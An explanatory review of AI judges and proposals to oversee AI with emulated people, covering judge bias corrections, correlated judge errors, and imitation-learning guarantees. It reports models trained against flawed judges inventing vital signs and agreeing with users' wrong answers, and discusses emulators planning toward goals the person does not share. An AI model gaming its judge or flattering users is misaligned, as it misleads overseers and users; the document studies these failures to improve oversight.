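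The method was tested on a model that wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded notes for being complete, including for listing vital signs such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes with invented readings. Another language model wrote a new rubric for the judge after seeing eight labeled notes. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labeled those notes in place of physicians.

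| Model | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after correcting the judge with eight ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after correcting the judge with eight envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The eight ordinary notes contained too little evidence of the problem because the original model rarely invented vital signs. The envelope notes prevented the damage, but quality rose by only 0.007 over the untrained model.

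The second test used trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1% after 256 labels on envelope answers. Collecting a label for every possible answer took 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

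This second test allowed only two answers per question, and the correction simply replaced the judge's score with the truth on labeled answers. On an open-ended task, the correction would have to generalize. The method also depends on the judge being close to the truth in the sense the theory requires, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can usually verify this. If the original model almost never produces some kind of bad output, a small sample may still miss it.

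### How many human labels a judge can replace

Developers also use judges to measure how good a new model is. If the judge is biased, they can correct its average verdict with a random sample of human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this correction can at most roughly halve the number of human labels needed.

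In the simplest case, every output is either right or wrong, human labels define which, and the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. The developer wants to know what share p of the model's outputs are right. Using human labels to correct the judge's verdicts in the best possible way multiplies the number of labels needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. If the judge matches human labels at most a fraction p of the time, and its verdicts correlate positively with them, ρ² can't exceed (2p − 1) / (2p). The developer then still needs at least 1 / (2p) of the labels it would need without the judge, which is more than half whenever p is below 1.

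If a model is right 90% of the time, measuring its accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point takes 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01² = 900 human labels without a judge. The table shows the number needed with different judges.

| Judge's errors per 100 outputs | Agreement with human labels | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approves all 10 wrong outputs | 90% | 900 |
| Approves 5 wrong outputs and rejects 5 right ones | 90% | 722 |
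| Rejects 10 right outputs | 90% | 500 |
| Rejects 2 right outputs | 98% | 167 |

The first three judges are equally accurate, but the first approves everything, so it saves no labels. The fourth is more accurate than the model it evaluates, so the limit doesn't apply. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the theorem allows. Krsteski and colleagues used a similar correction for simulated surveys, and it also did little to reduce the number of real answers needed.

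The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no available judge more accurate than they are. But it concerns the accuracy of verdicts, and checking an answer can be easier than producing it. An emulator of a good code reviewer could exceed the limit if it recognized correct programs more reliably than the AI system wrote them. The theorem also applies only to measuring an average score, so it doesn't limit how useful a judge can be for training or for finding individual errors.

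### Judges on unfamiliar questions and new models

Singh and colleagues tested fine-tuned judges of mathematical answers on questions and models that were not in the training data. Every judge was less accurate on new questions, as the fine-tuned survey emulator was on new experiments. Most also had more trouble with answers from newer, stronger models than with answers from older ones. Continuing to train a judge as new answers arrived gave a better balance between old and new models than training on answers from either alone.

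### Errors that judges share

Using several judges reduces error only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Pairs of accurate models did this more often, as did pairs with the same developer or base architecture.

More recent evidence suggests that using judges from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. If every pair of judges has this correlation, averaging the ten reduces random error only as much as averaging about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). Adding more judges with the same correlation can never reduce it more than averaging 4.8 independent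 judges would.

Judges of quite different designs can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper models built specifically to make decisions. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one cheaper judge. Passing cases from a cheap judge to a language model therefore helped only a little. The shared errors could come from shared training data, an overly literal reading of the rubric, or conventions that the human raters followed but never wrote down.

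A judge's errors are most harmful when the model it evaluates shares them. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs contain a mistake. A judge that misses a fifth of these mistakes wrongly approves 2% of all outputs, while one that shares the model's blind spots and misses three-fifths of the mistakes wrongly approves 6%. The judge in the table that agreed with human labels 90% of the time but saved none of them also erred by approving flawed outputs.

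Checking for contradictions can miss errors that judges share, because a shared error can be internally consistent (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026). When that happens, agreement between the judges makes them look more accurate than they are.

Even a known bias can be hard to correct without human labels. Many judges favor long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that subtracting the effect of length helps when length is unrelated to true quality. But on one set of real summaries, length correlated with human quality scores at 0.79, and the subtraction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries.

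## Proposals to oversee AI with emulated people

Developers train AI judges to give one kind of verdict and often have to collect new labels when the task changes. Several proposals call for emulating a whole person instead, so that the emulator could decide cases nobody had planned for. Thousands of copies could oversee AI systems around the clock with something like that person's judgment and values. Nobody has built such an emulator. The proposals differ mainly in what they would record and in how much knowledge the emulator would have before training.

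### What the emulators would learn from and decide

One early proposal is to record small households whose members take turns at a computer, responding by keyboard to text, images, audio and video. The emulator learns to imitate their keystrokes, using everything that appears between keystrokes as input. In the idealized version, it starts with no knowledge of people, only a huge list of programs that might have produced the keystrokes, and gives more weight to those that predict them well. Each household has a label, so the emulator can learn from all of them and still respond as a particular one. It would then do jobs such as monitoring computers, writing code and managing other emulators. Proponents hope that many fast copies could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. In a more modest plan, an emulator watches a powerful AI system and steps in whenever the person it emulates would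 have.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 proposal, credits Michael Cohen with advocating the same general direction but would record far more about one person, including brain activity and other biometric signals. A model that sees brain activity from the moment of a choice might only learn to read the choice from that activity, so the trainers would supply older and older brain data as training went on, until the model had to predict the choice. They would train the model from scratch instead of starting with a large pretrained model, which might be smarter than the person from the outset and so more dangerous if the method failed. The finished emulator would make any decision on the person's behalf, and might do research on AI alignment at 100 times human speed. The plan assumes that an emulated person would care at least a little about the original, and that other ways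 of aligning a smarter agent with someone are very hard.

*Guardian Angels* (2026), by the writer Gwern Branwen, proposes fine-tuning a language model of under 100 billion parameters on one user's writing. The base model would already contain a great deal of knowledge about people. Branwen has founded a startup to pursue the idea, and the prototype would use about a gigabyte of Branwen's own chat logs, essays and comments. The system would also put questions to the user and train on the answers, using disagreement among several fine-tuned copies to find informative questions. It would write drafts, screen messages for scams and supervise other AI agents, leaving only the hard decisions to the user. Branwen thinks it could work without help more than 99% of the time, but doesn't expect it to solve alignment in general or to oversee millions of superintelligent systems.

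One proposal is based on lifelogging, the continuous recording of one's own life. Over five years, 1,000 volunteers would wear cameras for 14 hours a day, producing about 25.6 million hours of video at an estimated cost below $2 million, or about 8 cents an hour. Developers would pretrain a large model on the video to predict what a person does next from everything that person's camera has recorded. The model would be a general simulator of human behavior, not built for any particular task, and the volunteers might gain a kind of digital survival. The cameras would also record people who never agreed to take part.

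*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews several ways to use brain data. Researchers could train a model on brain activity and behavior and give it a virtual body. They could also measure the brain's wiring and activity and simulate its cells in detail, though Mineault and colleagues expect this to take many years. Either kind of simulated mind would make its own decisions. A less ambitious option is to fine-tune an existing AI system on brain data, so that it does the same tasks but represents the world more as people do.

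Emulators of survey respondents sometimes gave the underlying language model's answer instead of the person's. Training a model from scratch on one person's records would avoid this, but the model would have to learn language and common sense, as well as the person's judgment, from those records alone.

### Handing control back to the person

Most theorems about imitation assume separate episodes, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) drop this assumption. Their example is a sales representative who emails real clients and can't restart a relationship after a mistake.

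Their imitator has a list of possible policies for the demonstrator, their name for the target agent, and each policy has a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Before each action, it ranks the policies by weight and keeps those for which

weight of the policy ≥ α × (total weight of this policy and all those ranked above it)

where α is a small number that the designer chooses. For each possible action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any of these leading policies gives it, and takes the action with that probability. It uses the remaining probability to hand control to the demonstrator.

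Suppose two leading policies remain for a code reviewer. Under one she approves a change 90% of the time, and under the other 60%. The imitator takes the lower of the two probabilities for each decision, so it approves 60% of the time, rejects 10% of the time and asks her the other 30%. It asks only when the policies disagree, so if both gave 60% for approval it would never ask, even though her decision would be less predictable.

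As long as the true policy of the person it imitates is among its leading candidates, the imitator can't choose any action on its own more often than she would. Even counting the times it asks her, each action is at most twice as likely as it would be with her in charge, and an action she would never take remains impossible.

The guarantees depend on w, the prior weight on the true policy. The probability that the true policy always stays among the leading ones is at least 1 − α/w, so setting α to w/100 makes it at least 99%. If θ is the probability of a query at a given step and there are |A| possible actions, then

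expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, queries become rarer over time, though they may never stop. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar bound on the differences between the imitator's and the demonstrator's action probabilities. They also show that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the true policy stays among the leading ones and the environment responds to both in the same way. The bound on the event's probability under the imitator falls very slowly as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator.

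The bounds are too loose for planning. If the imitator asked at every step, the sum of θ³ would equal the number of steps, so the formula doesn't rule this out until the number of steps exceeds the right-hand side. The table shows when this happens with two possible actions and α = w/100.

| Prior weight on the true policy | Decisions before the bound limits queries at all |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 billion |
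| 1 in 10 | 500 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10^19 |
| 1 in a million | 5 × 10^31 |

Queries can fall much faster than the theorem guarantees. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. The simulation had 531,441 candidate policies and 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which included a request. Over 20 runs, the imitator queried the agent an average of 487 times, and no client quit. If the candidates started with equal weights, the theorem's bound for this case is about 2 × 10^50.

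The theorem requires the true policy to be on the list, and the designer has to estimate its weight to choose α. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no model will match a real demonstrator exactly. The list can include every program that runs in linear time, with weights that halve for each additional bit of program length. This makes the imitator computable in principle, but comparing so many programs is far beyond any real computer.

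With these weights, each additional bit needed to describe the human demonstrator multiplies the query bound by about 16, because α has to shrink along with w and the bound grows as 1/w⁴. In the log-loss bound for separate episodes, an additional bit adds only a fixed number of episodes. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether their rate can be improved. They suggest recording many demonstrations first, which would quickly raise the weight on the true policy if most candidates often disagreed with it.

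### An information budget for one person

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behavior carries about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist, for example, enters 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Their estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to 30–50 for recognizing objects.

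At 10 bits per second, 16 waking hours give

10 × 16 × 3,600 = 576,000 bits a day

and 50 years give about 10.5 billion bits, or 1.3 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister make a similar calculation for how much a person could learn. Someone who absorbed information at this rate for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

Most records capture only a tiny part of the information in a person's behavior. A reviewer's yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, while five minutes of behavior would carry 3,000. A 100-word written comment carries about 500 bits, though much of that describes the code rather than the reviewer. Five years of lifelogging would capture about 115 megabytes of one volunteer's behavior, contained in some 57 terabytes of video at an ordinary streaming rate.

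An emulator may need less than 1.3 gigabytes of data. A person who flips a fair coin every second and writes down the result produces one bit of information per second for as long as she continues, but an emulator only has to pick heads or tails at random to match the distribution perfectly. Similarly, much of what a reviewer types depends on English grammar and the code in front of her, so a pretrained model can largely predict it. Branwen argues that the main differences in personality and moral values might take only kilobits to describe. But the stable differences between survey respondents were mostly in how they reacted to particular questions, so a description of broad traits would leave out most of what distinguishes a person.

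It isn't an upper bound either, because even a complete 50-year record may not show how a reviewer responds to rare situations such as sabotage. Noise also increases the amount of data needed. Answering a single yes-or-no question, such as whether she approves 52% of a certain kind of change rather than 50%, takes about 6,800 verdicts at 95% confidence. The emulator also needs a record of what she was responding to, which can be far larger than the record of her responses.

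The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate." He accepted the argument as it applies to conscious tasks, so his objection matters more for emulating a whole body than for emulating someone who reviews code.

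Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the estimate counts only choices that affect the outcome of a task, so pressing the same key harder does not increase it. Jiang leaves open whether people have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never reaches their behavior. If they do, brain recordings might help an emulator in ways that a record of behavior could not.

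The estimate also depends on what researchers count and how well they can predict it. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second when counting sounds but 13 when counting words. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) explains that researchers calculate such rates from the probabilities a predictive model assigns to each unit, so a better model would probably give a lower rate for the same recording.

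Using 39 bits per second would raise the 50-year total to about 5 gigabytes. But many of the measurements come from experts working at full speed, and the average typist in a large Finnish study typed only 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second. Zheng and Meister say that people need 10 bits per second only in the most demanding situations. So 1.3 gigabytes is probably too high as a measure of the deliberate choices in an ordinary life.

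### Planning toward slightly wrong ends

People often decide by planning, so a model that predicts their decisions well will probably learn to plan. Critics of human imitation worry that the model might plan better than the person it emulates, toward goals that person doesn't share. This could happen because planning in general may be simpler to represent than planning with a particular person's limits and habits, and because the model will learn the person's goals imperfectly.

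Supporters reply that the records would rule this out. A powerful planner with different goals would have acted differently from the person, so a Bayesian learner would soon discard that hypothesis. They add that small errors in an emulator's goals should do little harm if it is otherwise as cautious and limited as a human. Critics answer that neural networks don't learn like an ideal Bayesian, and might become capable planners before they learn human caution and limits.

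The supporters' reply rules out planners that would have behaved differently from the person in the recorded cases, but not one that acts exactly like the person until it meets an opportunity the records don't contain. Cohen and colleagues' imitator is protected even against this kind of planner, as long as the person's true policy is among the leading policies. The dangerous policy then can't make the imitator take an action the person never would, and the imitator makes a query when the two policies disagree.

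An ordinary neural network has no explicit list of policies to compare. Branwen's set of fine-tuned models is a rough substitute for one. But models trained on the same person's records may make the same mistakes, as AI judges often do, and the system would then act without asking.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* discusses another version of the worry, that predicting a person can take more intelligence than being that person. It attributes this version to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. An emulator could behave like a reviewer by following one plausible line of reasoning to a verdict. But to do well in training, it must give a high probability to the verdict she actually reached, which may require considering many lines of reasoning she might have followed. Training could therefore favor a system smarter than she is.

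The proposed remedy is the brain data. If these data make her next action almost certain, the emulator has to follow only one line of reasoning, and greater intelligence gives it no advantage. But the plan also calls for older brain data as training proceeds, which makes her actions uncertain again and could restore the advantage of greater intelligence.

### Learning, unfamiliar questions and missing surroundings

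A reviewer who discovers a new kind of attack may be stricter for years afterward. An emulator with fixed weights can keep notes about the attack but may not change as she would. The household proposal has a similar weakness. When the emulator asks the real people for help, they have time to review only a small part of what it has done, perhaps the last 100 actions. So it learns to work like someone who keeps forgetting the project and has to rely on notes, which would be a serious handicap in a long programming task.

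Branwen proposes to keep fine-tuning the model on the user's latest writing and answers, while repeating a little old data so that it doesn't forget what it learned earlier. This would help the emulator follow changes in the user, but it would not show how the user would have changed after seeing what the emulator has seen. An emulator running 100 times faster than a person would go through three months of experience in less than a day. Learning how a particular person changes over such periods is hard, because even a 50-year record contains only 200 separate three-month periods.

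A faster emulator also meets more situations that the person has never faced. It might have to judge a kind of AI behavior that didn't exist when the recordings ended, or it might find evidence that it is an emulator. Supporters reply that it needs to be accurate only in the situations it will meet, and that it can ask the person about unfamiliar ones. Asking works best when the decision can wait. Branwen suggests that in military uses, officials might have to catch up later and correct errors before events had gone too far. This wouldn't help if an error was irreversible.

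The person being emulated may also answer badly. Mineault and colleagues point out that people have biases, fight wars and can be manipulated, and that a faithful copy would reproduce these faults. They add that a copy may behave in unintended ways when its inputs differ from the original's, just as identical twins can lead very different lives. They recommend copying selected traits, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, instead of a whole mind. This would avoid some human faults, but someone would have to choose the traits and check that they still worked without the rest of the mind.

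*Alignment as uploading with more steps* identifies missing information about a person's surroundings as the biggest obstacle to its proposal. If a colleague warns the reviewer over lunch about a programmer, and the records begin when she returns to her desk, the emulator has to guess what was said. To predict her well, it would need to model her colleagues and the rest of her world, so it would no longer emulate only her.

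The proposed solution is to record the person in a carefully constructed environment where the data include everything outside her that affects her choices. But a more controlled environment also makes her experience less varied, so the records may contain too little variety to show how she would act elsewhere. Body cameras would record the lunch and many other ordinary situations, but they would miss her private thoughts and whatever happened while the camera was off.

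Even an accurate emulator might be too inefficient to compete with other AI systems. Critics argue that a dangerous system could succeed with a rough model of people, while a safe emulator has to reproduce a person's values in detail. Supporters answer that a system trying to take over the world would also need to predict how people would respond, so it would need much of the same knowledge. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts that pure imitation would probably be much less efficient than pretraining a large model and then improving it with reinforcement learning. Its plan therefore depends on a pause in more dangerous AI development, or on emulators that can improve themselves without losing the person's values.
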